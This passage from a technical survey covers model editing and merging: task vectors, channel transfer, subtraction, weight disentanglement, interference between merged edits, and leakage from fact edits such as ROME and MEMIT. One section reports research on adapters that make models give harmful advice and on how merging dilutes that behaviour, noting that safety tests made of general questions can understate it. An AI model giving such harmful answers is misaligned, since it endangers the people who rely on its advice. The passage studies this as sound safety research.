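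### Transferring only the channels that differ

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger and more recent models. Specialised training often damages other abilities, and the paper's method, ACT, is designed to restore a lost ability from a sibling model that still has it.

ACT edits individual channels, each of which is one output of a weight matrix and corresponds to one row. It gives the damaged model and its sibling the same questions and measures how much each channel's output differs between them, averaged over the answer tokens. It ranks all the channels by this difference and selects about the top 1% for each ability. It then edits only the selected rows of the damaged model, adding λ times the difference between the sibling's weights and the damaged model's. With λ = 0.4, each selected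 row moves 40% of the way towards the sibling. An optional last step briefly fine-tunes the whole model on 1,500 examples per ability.

Ranking channels by activity picks out different channels than ranking them by how much their weights changed. For four abilities that Jin and colleagues checked, the two top-1% lists shared only about 4% to 6% of their channels. This agrees with the grafting result that the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

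The main test used two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised for mathematics. The mathematics model was strong at mathematics in English and Chinese but had become worse than the general model at science questions in nine other languages. Jin and colleagues tried to restore its ability to answer those science questions without weakening its mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics (2 languages) | Science (9 languages) |
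|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0% | 25.5% |
| Mathematics model | 88.2% | 12.3% |
| + full task vector | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| + ACT, no fine-tuning | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| + fine-tuning alone | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| + ACT and fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% |

Without fine-tuning, ACT changed 4.7% of the weights, recovered more than the full task vector did, and lowered the mathematics score by less than a point. With fine-tuning, it closed about half of the gap in science but lowered the mathematics score by three points.

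The experiment gives no evidence that ACT restored any scientific ability. The science questions come from GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The general model did no better than guessing in these languages, so it had little scientific ability to transfer. The mathematics model scored far below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form. ACT may have restored some of the ability to answer in Korean or Bengali in the expected format.

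Jin and colleagues' lists of top channels seem to separate languages much better than subjects, as Armstrong and colleagues found for neurons. The top channels for English mathematics and English science overlapped by 68%, although Jin and colleagues describe channels for different abilities as naturally disentangled. Those for English and Arabic mathematics overlapped by only 25%. In models based on LLaMA-2, the channels for mathematics, science and code in English overlapped by 82% to 89%.

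Jin and colleagues also merged three specialised LLaMA-2 models. ACT averaged 41.8% across mathematics, science and code, compared with 41.6% for ordinary task arithmetic. Their masks kept 90% of the channels for each ability, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether a small set of channels is enough.

### Why deleting is harder than adding

Two different operations go by the name of subtracting a task vector. If someone has just fine-tuned a model, subtracting the whole vector gives

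θ(fine-tuned) − τ = θ(pretrained)

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as subtracting the task vector τ from the fine-tuned model, which restores the pretrained weights exactly. Ilharco's experiments instead subtract a scaled task vector from the pretrained model, giving θ(pretrained) − λτ, to try to remove something the model learned before the task vector existed.

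Subtracting a task vector may remove little of a skill that the model learned mostly in pretraining. Consider a model with one weight, *w*, where 0 means no skill at a task and 1 means mastery. If pretraining leaves *w* at 0.9 and fine-tuning raises it to 1, the task vector is 0.1. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model restores 0.9, but subtracting it from the pretrained model only lowers *w* to 0.8. Removing the skill from the pretrained model would require scaling the vector by λ = 9, and in a real network a step nine times as long as fine-tuning would probably damage everything else. If pretraining had left *w* at 0.1, the vector would be 0.9, and λ ≈ 0.11 would be enough.

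The vector captures what the model still had to learn about the task, not what it could already do. If the model already fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged and there is no vector to subtract.

Ilharco and colleagues found this pattern in their own results and list it as a limitation of the method. The more a CLIP model gained from fine-tuning on a task, the more it lost when they subtracted the vector. Scene recognition had gained only 14 points and was the hardest to remove. Leaving out the scene categories that overlap with ImageNet made little difference to the control test, which counts against their first suspicion that the scenes were too similar to ImageNet's pictures. Toxicity in GPT-2 was an unusually easy case. The model rarely wrote toxic text before fine-tuning, which raised the rate twelvefold and gave the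 vector a very clear direction.

The one-weight model exaggerates the difficulty, because subtraction can remove much more than fine-tuning added. Digit recognition gained 23 points from fine-tuning and lost 74 from subtraction. But removing hazardous knowledge from a capable model is the least favourable case, because the model already knows much of what the fine-tuning data would teach it. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmful material and subtracting the difference did not remove all of its harmful knowledge. For behaviours that are already strong, Ilharco and colleagues recommend a different vector, made by gradient ascent and then scaled down. On the image tasks, this gave a better trade-off between target and control than ordinary subtraction.

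Subtraction can also remove more than intended. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes an experiment with Phi-1.5, a small language model, in which subtracting the vector for one Harry Potter book also damaged the model's performance on another. Performance on a less closely related text fell by less.

A skill learned in fine-tuning isn't always easy to subtract either. Subtracting a vector cancels it exactly only if that same vector was added to the model earlier. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested what happens when it wasn't, using a robot controller built on a small Qwen2.5 model. One version of the controller had learned ten skills together, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they trained a separate expert, computed its task vector, and subtracted that from the ten-skill model. They then ran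 each edited controller in simulation on all ten skills.

Subtracting a skill's vector at full strength cut that skill to 15% success or less in five cases, while the other skills kept on average 58% of their original success rate. Subtraction failed to remove three skills, two of which still succeeded every time. For the last two, it removed every other skill along with the target. At 1.5 times full strength, the robot failed at everything. A random change of the same size did much less harm to the target skill, so the vectors carried information about their skills.

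Wang and colleagues then chose the best strength for each of the five removable skills and tested from new starting positions. The removed skills all stayed at 0% success, but the other skills kept on average between 4% and 78% of their success, depending on which skill was subtracted. Each edit seriously damaged at least one skill it should have left alone. Restricting the drawer edit to any one group of layers left most of the target skill intact, so choosing better layers to subtract from would not obviously have solved the problem.

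These controllers are much smaller than current language models, and a robot's skills share movements in a way that text tasks may not. A single wrong movement can also ruin a whole attempt, so the test is strict. Still, the skills came from fine-tuning, which should have made them easy to subtract. The expert's vector is one set of changes to the starting weights that produces a skill, and the ten-skill model had evidently learned some of its skills through different changes.

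## What happens when several edits are combined

A task vector records a change that worked on the pretrained model's weights. When a developer adds two vectors, each is applied to weights that the other has changed, so its effect may be different. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, report that separate fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model averaged 92.8% on eight image tasks and 91.3% on twenty. Combining the versions into a single model by adding their task vectors reduced these averages to 71.1% and 61.3%.

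### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, describe the ideal case, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector changes the model's output on its own task's inputs and nowhere else. If *f*(*x*; θ) is the output for input *x* with weights θ, and θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, then

*f*(*x*; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = *f*(*x*; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if *x* is an input of task *i*

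*f*(*x*; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = *f*(*x*; θ₀) if *x* belongs to none of the tasks

for every choice of the strengths α within some range. Given a picture of a traffic sign, a model with eight vectors must behave exactly like the model with the traffic-sign vector alone. The strengths can be negative, so the definition covers deletion as well as addition. It doesn't require the edits to be any good, since a vector that ruins its own task can still leave all the others alone.

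The definition assumes that no two tasks share inputs. That is reasonable for image datasets but much less so for language. A word problem in Spanish is an input for both a mathematics edit and a Spanish edit, and the definition does not specify what the model should do with it.

Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks:

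ξ(α₁, α₂) = *d*₁ + *d*₂

where *d*₁ is the share of task 1's inputs on which the model with both edits predicts a different label from the model with edit 1 alone, and *d*₂ is the same for task 2. If the second edit changes 5% of predictions on the first task and the first edit changes 10% on the second, the error is 0.15. In a CLIP model, the error was small when both strengths were small and grew once they exceeded 1.

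### Two sources of interference

A Taylor expansion shows where the error comes from. Take an input from task *i* and let the output be a single number, such as the score of the correct label. Let *g* be the gradient of that output at the pretrained weights, and let *H* be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. To second order, the change in output with both edits in place is the sum of

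effect of edit *i* alone: *g*·τᵢ + ½ τᵢᵀ*H*τᵢ

effect of edit *j* alone: *g*·τⱼ + ½ τⱼᵀ*H*τⱼ

cross term: τᵢᵀ*H*τⱼ

The product *g*·τⱼ is first-order interference. It is large when edit *j* moves weights that task *i*'s inputs are sensitive to, and a tester can find it by applying edit *j* alone and checking task *i*. The cross term appears only when both edits are present, so testing edits one at a time can't reveal it.

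A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can fail through the cross term alone. Suppose both weights start at 0, the correct output for each task is 1, and

output on task 1 = *a*(1 − *b*)

output on task 2 = *b*(1 + *a*)

Edit 1 raises *a* to 1, and edit 2 raises *b* to 1.

| Edits | *a* | *b* | Task 1 output | Task 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
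| Edit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Edit 1 at 1.62, edit 2 at 0.38 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |

Each edit alone solves its own task and leaves the other unchanged, so the edits look modular when tested separately. Applied together at full strength, they fail on both tasks. For task 1, the first-order effect of edit 2 is zero, but the cross term is −1, which cancels all of the improvement from edit 1. For task 2, the cross term is +1, so the output overshoots. The last row gives rounded strengths at which both tasks work, so the model can do both.

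Reducing the strengths helps because halving both edits halves the first-order effects but quarters the cross term. This fits the low error that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found close to the pretrained weights, and it helps explain why the best strength for adding task vectors is usually below 1.

### What pretraining contributes

To test whether any network can combine edits this way, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The small CLIP architecture averaged 48.5% accuracy when they trained it from scratch on each of eight tasks. With all eight vectors added, it scored 5.5%, about the same as with no training. The same sum reached 71.4% when they started from pretrained weights. They conclude that weight disentanglement arises during pretraining.

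One might suspect that a random network simply has to move much further to learn a task, which would make the cross terms larger. A second version of the experiment counts against this. It used linearised networks, in which the output is by construction a linear function of the weights:

*f*(*x*; θ) = *f*(*x*; θ₀) + *g*·(θ − θ₀)

A network that is linear in its weights has no second derivatives with respect to them, and therefore no cross terms. Adding edits still failed when such a network started from random weights (27.8% on single tasks, 3.8% combined). First-order interference must have caused the failure, so pretraining apparently reduces that as well.

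Linearising a pretrained model improves both addition and subtraction. Fine-tuning the linearised version of the small CLIP model raised the eight-task score from 71.4% to 76.5%. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted a vector to remove its task, accuracy on that task fell to 10.9% with linearisation and 24.0% without it, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was almost the same in both cases. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty based on K-FAC, the curvature approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to sort weights, and reports an error consistently close to zero when both edits have the same strength.

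The drawback of linearised fine-tuning is that models do somewhat worse on the individual tasks. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) reports averages of 87.5% for linearised fine-tuning and 93.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on six image tasks. Most published models come from ordinary fine-tuning, so most work on interference tries to repair their task vectors instead.

### What each remedy removes

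TIES removes small and conflicting changes before combining task vectors, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 10% in the paper's experiments) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then chooses a sign, positive or negative, and discards changes with the opposite sign. Finally, it combines the remaining changes. Suppose three vectors would change one weight by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4. TIES chooses the positive sign, drops the −0.4 and averages the other two to get +0.35, whereas plain addition would give +0.3. The third task loses its change to that weight, even if its performance depended on it.

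DARE deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest, so after deleting 90% it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. *Souper-Model* (2025) credits DARE with showing that 90% to 99% of the changes can be deleted without loss of performance. This is possible because an edit's first-order effect is a sum over a great many weights, and ten times a random tenth of such a sum is usually close to the whole. Two vectors that each keep a random tenth of their changes overlap on only about 1% of the weights, but if the deletions are independent, the average first-order interference and the average cross term are unchanged.

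TSV works on directions instead of individual weights. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix in a task vector into components, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes another to its output. If an arithmetic component and a code component read nearly the same direction, text about code will trigger the arithmetic change. TSV keeps the strongest components of each task and adjusts their directions to be nearly perpendicular across tasks. It doesn't use any text to do this, so a real input can still lie partly along both directions.

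Ramesh and colleagues' method, Resolving Interference (RI), retrains each fine-tuned model, or expert, before the merge so that it disturbs the others less. The loss for expert *i* has two parts:

loss = *D*(expert *i* before, expert *i* after) on task *i*'s inputs + *D*(pretrained model, expert *i* after) on the other tasks' inputs

where *D* is the KL divergence between two sets of predictions. The first part preserves the expert's skill, and the second pulls its behaviour elsewhere back to that of the pretrained model. This is nearly the definition of weight disentanglement turned into a training objective. It needs example inputs for every task but no correct answers.

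In one test, Ramesh and colleagues took an expert model for reading house numbers and added the task vectors of seven other expert models at full strength. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. When they used retrained versions of the seven vectors, it fell only to 94.9%.

None of the four remedies repairs the two-weight model. Its edits change different weights, so TIES has no disagreement to resolve. The edits are already perpendicular, and each leaves the other task's output unchanged, so RI's loss is zero before any retraining. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that retraining experts separately can't rule out interactions after a merge. But the house-number test suggests that these interactions do little damage in practice once the experts have been retrained.

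### How the methods compare on language models

Ramesh and colleagues also merged five experts, one each for following instructions, writing code, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning, in each of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The comparison includes AdaMerging, which chooses the strength of each vector in each layer to make the merged model's predictions more confident, and AdaRank, which also chooses which singular components to keep. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, with and without RI.

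| Method | Llama | Llama with RI | Gemma | Gemma with RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 66.5 | – | 68.6 | – |
| Plain addition | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| TSV | 66.0 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| AdaMerging | 58.4 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| AdaRank | 62.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 70.1 |

Plain addition did surprisingly well here, and TIES did slightly worse on both models. Differences of about a point probably mean little. RI improved every method, most of all the two that had done badly without it. It used the benchmarks' own questions, without the answers, as its example inputs. On the image tasks, retraining on separate training pictures worked just as well, so access to the test questions is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

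A merged model can match its experts on average while losing much of what one of them contributed. On Llama, plain addition lowered the instruction-following score from 60.8 to 48.8, and AdaMerging lowered it to 18.1. The merged models scored higher on the safety test than the safety expert did, which offset part of this loss in the average.

Hitit and colleagues found smaller gains from merging models that weren't designed to be combined. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they collected twelve fine-tuned versions published by other people, merged between two and twelve at a time, and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only plain addition reliably beat the original model, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed very close to the original model's score, which is unsurprising because the settings they selected for it also scaled the combined change down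 to a tenth. Their test measures general improvement, not whether each version's special skill survived.

### Abilities that nobody trained

Fine-tuning often changes behaviour that no one was training. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) examines what merging does to these side effects, which it calls emergent capabilities. Its main examples are LoRA adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice. Models with these adapters also give harmful answers to general questions unrelated to medicine or money, and this is the emergent behaviour.

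The researchers mixed each adapter with one trained for an unrelated, harmless task, scaling the two to the same size. The table shows how much of each behaviour remained in a mixture of 80% medical adapter and 20% harmless adapter.

| Merging rule | Qwen2.5-14B, trained | Qwen2.5-14B, emergent | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 70% | 55% | 69% | 44% |
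| DARE | 76% | 56% | 69% | 43% |
| DARE with TIES | 59% | 39% | 49% | 33% |
| TIES | 50% | 26% | 36% | 14% |

The rules that resolve sign conflicts did the most damage, and every rule damaged the emergent behaviour more than the trained one. Zhou and Rodolà describe interference-aware methods in general as the most destructive, but DARE, one of these methods, did as little damage as plain mixing. They tested neither TSV nor RI.

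They also describe the harsher rules as somewhat more selective against emergent behaviour, but the evidence for that is weaker. In Qwen, plain mixing with 30% of the harmless adapter left 50% of the trained behaviour, the same as TIES with 20%, but it left 34% of the emergent behaviour, compared with 26% for TIES. A similar comparison for DARE with TIES shows no disadvantage for plain mixing. Most of the extra loss therefore seems to result from stronger dilution.

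The emergent behaviour seems to fade first because the adapter stores it less redundantly. When Zhou and Rodolà kept a random 60% of an unmerged adapter's changes, about 30% of the trained behaviour survived in Qwen and 20% in Llama, but no more than about 10% of the emergent behaviour survived in either. Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes did much less harm, preserving 86% of the trained behaviour in Qwen and 74% of the emergent behaviour, so the trimming step in TIES is probably not the main cause of the fading.

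An emergent behaviour mostly survives mixing if both adapters have it. An equal mixture of the medical and financial adapters kept more than 90% of the harmful answers to general questions in both models, compared with about 1% when one of the adapters was harmless.

Merging can also fail to produce an ability that joint training would have produced. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's activations. One had learned a classification task, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third both together. In 23.7% of attempts, the third also extracted a secret word that the other model had been trained to conceal. Neither of the first two exceeded 9.5%, and no mixture of them exceeded 12.6%, although the best mixture kept 84% of the jointly trained adapter's classification ability.

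The two adapters' changes were almost perpendicular, so this is not interference in the usual sense. Joint training had moved the weights in directions that neither adapter contained. The best weighted sum of the two adapters' changes reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained change in one model and 30% in another, measured by squared size, and removing conflicts between the adapters can't supply the rest.

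Tests on the trained tasks miss emergent behaviours, which are changes on inputs outside those tasks. Weight disentanglement also rules them out, because it requires a combined model to behave like the pretrained model on any input outside the listed tasks. A perfectly disentangled edit would therefore have no emergent effects, and RI trains experts towards that on whatever other tasks a developer supplies. This is desirable when the side effects are harmful, but it could also remove useful generalisation, such as a mathematics expert's improvement at logic puzzles, even as scores on the listed tasks improve.

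Testing only for the side effect is misleading too. With 40% of the harmless adapter in the mixture, the medical adapter in Qwen kept 10% of its harmful answers to general questions but 37% of its bad medical advice. A safety test made up of general questions would make this model look much safer than it is.

### Predicting interference before a merge

Measuring interference normally requires building the merged model first. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends a table of pairwise differences, in which each entry is the score on task *i* after merging with task *j*, minus the score on task *i* without *j*. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and every change in the strength of an edit requires new measurements.

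To predict the result, Hidekel and Raviv take the model fine-tuned on task *i*, calculate how fast its outputs begin to change as the weights move along τⱼ, and multiply this derivative by the strength of the planned edit. For a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, this takes about as long as running the model 2.4 times.

The derivative has to come from the fine-tuned model that will receive the edit. The gradient there is approximately *g* + *H*τᵢ, so multiplying it by τⱼ gives

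*g*·τⱼ + τᵢᵀ*H*τⱼ

which includes the cross term. The gradient at the pretrained weights gives only the first part. In the two-weight model, the derivative at edit 1's weights correctly predicts that edit 2 will lower task 1's output by 1, while the derivative at the starting weights predicts no change.

Real image models behave similarly. Hidekel and Raviv tested all 30 ordered pairs of six tasks in CLIP and compared the direction of the predicted change in outputs with that of the actual change. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, predictions from the derivative at the receiving model scored 0.95, while those from the derivative at the pretrained model scored 0.12. Most of the interference in these models therefore depends on what the first edit has already done. In most cases, the predicted change had turned by 45 degrees within about the first 20 of the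 2,000 fine-tuning steps.

At a strength of 0.2, the method predicted accuracy after the edit with an average error of 0.13 percentage points. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.26, so interference at that strength was slight. The method is more useful for individual images. It identified 82% of the predictions that changed, and 79% of those it flagged did change. When the same number of images was selected by the model's lowest confidence instead, 57% changed. Similarity between the task vectors predicted the loss of accuracy poorly, with a correlation of 0.12, against 0.75 for the derivative at a strength of 0.4.

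The predictions get worse as the edit gets larger. For complete merges of six tasks, predictions of the final accuracy from a single derivative were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Taking derivatives at two places along the path from the expert to the merged model reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

Hidekel and Raviv also use these derivatives to choose the strength of each vector, the kind of adjustment that fixes the two-weight model. This raised average accuracy by 3.1 points for a six-task merge. Optimising the strengths on the real merged network raised it by about as much but took more than three times as long. Using derivatives from the pretrained model instead lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

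The evidence for language models is thin. In pilot experiments on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the derivative at the receiving model again predicted the direction of change better than the one at the pretrained model, though by a smaller margin. In Pythia-410M, the predictions correlated at 0.77 with changes in how well the model predicted existing text, but at only 0.02 with damage to text the model wrote itself. One possible reason is that a single different word early in an answer can change everything the model writes after it, and a prediction made on fixed text can't account for that. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) argues more generally that interference measured at a model's outputs does not track whether a merge collapses.

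## Why an edit to one behaviour changes others

Task vectors can interfere with each other when someone adds them to the same model, and even one small edit can disturb behaviours it wasn't aimed at. Suppose a developer changes a single weight matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The model also uses that matrix to answer questions about every other subject, so the edit shifts the matrix's output for nearly all of them. The size of each shift depends on how much the model's internal direction for that subject overlaps with its direction for the Space Needle.

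### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network stores its features in superposition when it uses these extra directions.

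To see when this happens, they trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

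Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another because their directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures this overlap, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is active at strength 1, the network therefore gets a false reading of 0.31 for each of that feature's two neighbours. It also gets −0.81 for the other two features, but a later step sets negative values to zero. The arrangement is still worthwhile when features are rare, because they seldom occur together and their false readings seldom add up.

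Once features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Take *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions and write the cosine of every pair in a table, including each direction with itself. As a matrix, this table has at most *m* nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to *n*. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared cosines, is smallest when they are equal, and is then *n*²/*m*. The directions paired with themselves account for *n* of this total. Spreading the remainder over the other *n*(*n* − 1) entries gives

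average squared cosine ≥ (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

At least one pair of features must have a squared cosine at or above the average, so the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is at least the square root of the smallest possible average. This limit is called the Welch bound. It is about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 0.61 for five features in two dimensions. When the five features are arranged as a pentagon, the largest cosine is 0.81, ignoring sign.

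Once the number of features is large, adding more hardly raises the bound, which is only 0.032 for a million features in 1,000 dimensions. Directions chosen at random typically overlap by the same amount, so training can't reduce the average overlap of so many features much below the random level. It can raise individual overlaps, and probably does for features with related meanings.

A trained network has thresholds that can filter out small false readings, such as those from an overlap of 0.03, but an edit made after training has no such filter of its own.

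### What one edit does to every other key

The effect of an edit on other inputs is easiest to calculate for ROME, the rank-one method for changing a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a store that maps keys to values. The key, *k*, is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name. The value, *Wk*, is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream, and it carries information about the subject.

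To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key *k*ₑ, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It then searches for a value *v*ₑ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The difference between the new value and the old one is *r* = *v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ, and the edit is

new *W* = *W* + *r* (*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

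The matrix *C* records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia.

Multiplying the added term by any other key *k* gives the leakage onto that key:

change in output = *r* × (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

If *k* is the Space Needle's own key, the fraction is 1 and the edit has its full effect. For any other key, the output moves along the same vector *r* but by a different amount, so the outputs for other landmarks also shift slightly from Seattle towards Paris. If all keys have length 1 and *C* plays no role, the fraction is the cosine between the two keys, so a cosine of 0.1 means the output shifts by 10% of the full edit.

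*C* steers leakage away from common keys. Suppose keys have two dimensions and *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so ordinary text uses the first dimension much more heavily. The edited key points halfway between the two. With a plain inner product, the edit would leak 71% of its size onto a key along either dimension. With *C*⁻¹, the leakage onto the common key falls to 1.4%, but the leakage onto the rare key rises to 140%. This is sensible if the rare directions are unimportant, but if they are only rare in Wikipedia, the model may need them for something else.

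### How leakage adds up

One edit with an overlap of 0.1 might go unnoticed, but leakage accumulates over many edits. The table shows the total leakage onto a single other key, as a multiple of one edit's intended effect, assuming a plain inner product and edits of equal size.

| Number of edits | Overlap 0.03, random signs | Overlap 0.03, aligned | Overlap 0.1, random signs | Overlap 0.1, aligned |
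|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 300 | 10 | 1,000 |

When edits have side effects with random signs on a behaviour that none of them target, most of these effects cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. If the side effects all push in the same direction, they add up, so a hundred edits with an overlap of 0.1 change that behaviour ten times as much as one edit changes its target.

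Measurements in real models partly support the random case. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports that overlaps between stored facts average about zero but have a heavy tail, so a few pairs overlap far more than the rest. A long series of edits would then do little damage to most keys but a lot to a minority.

Edits made one after another may not stay independent. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ten successive edits to BLIP2-OPT, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compared which weights each edit changed most. The early edits changed different weights, but the later ones kept changing the same small set, which Li and colleagues call an "edit core". The later edits also mostly changed the weights in similar directions, so their effects added up instead of cancelling, and the model gradually lost the earlier edits.

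Ten edits is a very short series, and they all came from MEND, a method that uses a second network, trained beforehand, to produce the edits. That network may tend to change certain weights, in which case the core would be a product of MEND more than of BLIP2-OPT. Nobody appears to have shown that ROME-style edits concentrate in the same way.

### Repeated edits can break a model

By 2024, researchers knew that editing facts could damage unrelated abilities. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of this history. Gu and colleagues (2024) changed less than 1% of a LLaMA model's parameters in a single editing pass, and its accuracy outside the edited domain fell to nearly zero. Repeated edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once, eliminated the ability to solve mathematical problems. Gupta and colleagues (2024) described the forgetting as gradual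 at first and then catastrophic.

If leakage through overlapping keys causes this damage, edits with more similar keys should cause more damage. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) comes close to testing this by comparing two places to attach each edit. The usual place is the subject's name, which differs from one edit to the next. The other is the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have similar keys.

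They also varied whether each new edit protected the earlier ones. The protection adds the keys of past edits to the matrix *C*, which marks those directions as in use, so the next edit avoids them. The table gives the share of inserted facts that Llama-3-8B produced.

| Edit attached to | Past edits protected | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | No | 26.3% | 0% |
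| Last token of the prompt | Yes | 54.7% | 0% |
| Subject's name | No | 79.7% | 0% |
| Subject's name | Yes | 96.8% | 95.6% |

After 2,000 edits, only the model with distinct keys and protection still worked. It scored 59.8 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, while the other three scored 10.0. Under the scoring rule Liu and colleagues used, a model that chose the same letter for every question would score roughly 10.

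Protecting inserted facts also preserves the model's general abilities, which Liu and colleagues explain by the total change to the weights. They prove that if successive edits don't pull in opposite directions, protection makes the sum of all the edits smaller. They also tried cruder ways of shrinking the edits, such as doubling the weight on the Wikipedia sample or protecting random keys instead of the real ones. These helped somewhat, but more of the insertions failed. The directions an edit avoids apparently matter as well as its size.

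### Why locality tests miss the damage

Papers on fact editing normally include a locality test, which checks that the edit didn't change other facts. Kwon and colleagues point out that these other facts usually come from the same dataset as the edits. Such a test can detect that changing the model's answer about the Space Needle's location also changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower's, but not that the model has lost the ability to write programs.

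They argue that mathematics and code are especially vulnerable to side effects because editing methods estimate *C* from Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles rarely use the directions a model needs for solving equations or closing brackets, so those directions appear unused. The edit then leaks into them, as in the two-dimensional example, where the rare key received 140% of the edit.

To test this, Kwon and colleagues changed only the text used to estimate *C*. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, whose training data is public, once with *C* estimated from Wikipedia and once with *C* estimated from a sample of the model's pretraining text.

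| Text used to estimate *C* | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 52.7% | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| OLMo-2's pretraining mixture | 55.2% | 48.5% | 23.8% |

The broader sample raised scores by 2.5 points on MMLU, 13.3 on mathematics and 9.8 on programming, though the edits themselves worked slightly less well. Since the editing method was the same in both cases, the choice of text must have caused the difference, which is good evidence for their explanation.

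Most developers don't publish their training data, so Kwon and colleagues propose a substitute called Moir. It gives the model a single random token, lets it write from there, and estimates *C* from the generated text. This works about as well as using the real pretraining mixture and sometimes better, perhaps because later training has changed which directions the model uses. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K when *C* was estimated with Moir and 10.9% when it was estimated from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version kept nearly its original score on MMLU, so that test alone would have shown almost none of the damage.

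Kwon and colleagues don't claim to know whether the damaged models had lost the ability to reason or only their step-by-step answer format. Moir delays the damage more than it prevents it. In OLMo-2, a combined score over six benchmarks fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000, although a single failed benchmark can bring this kind of average close to zero.

### Editing only where nothing is stored

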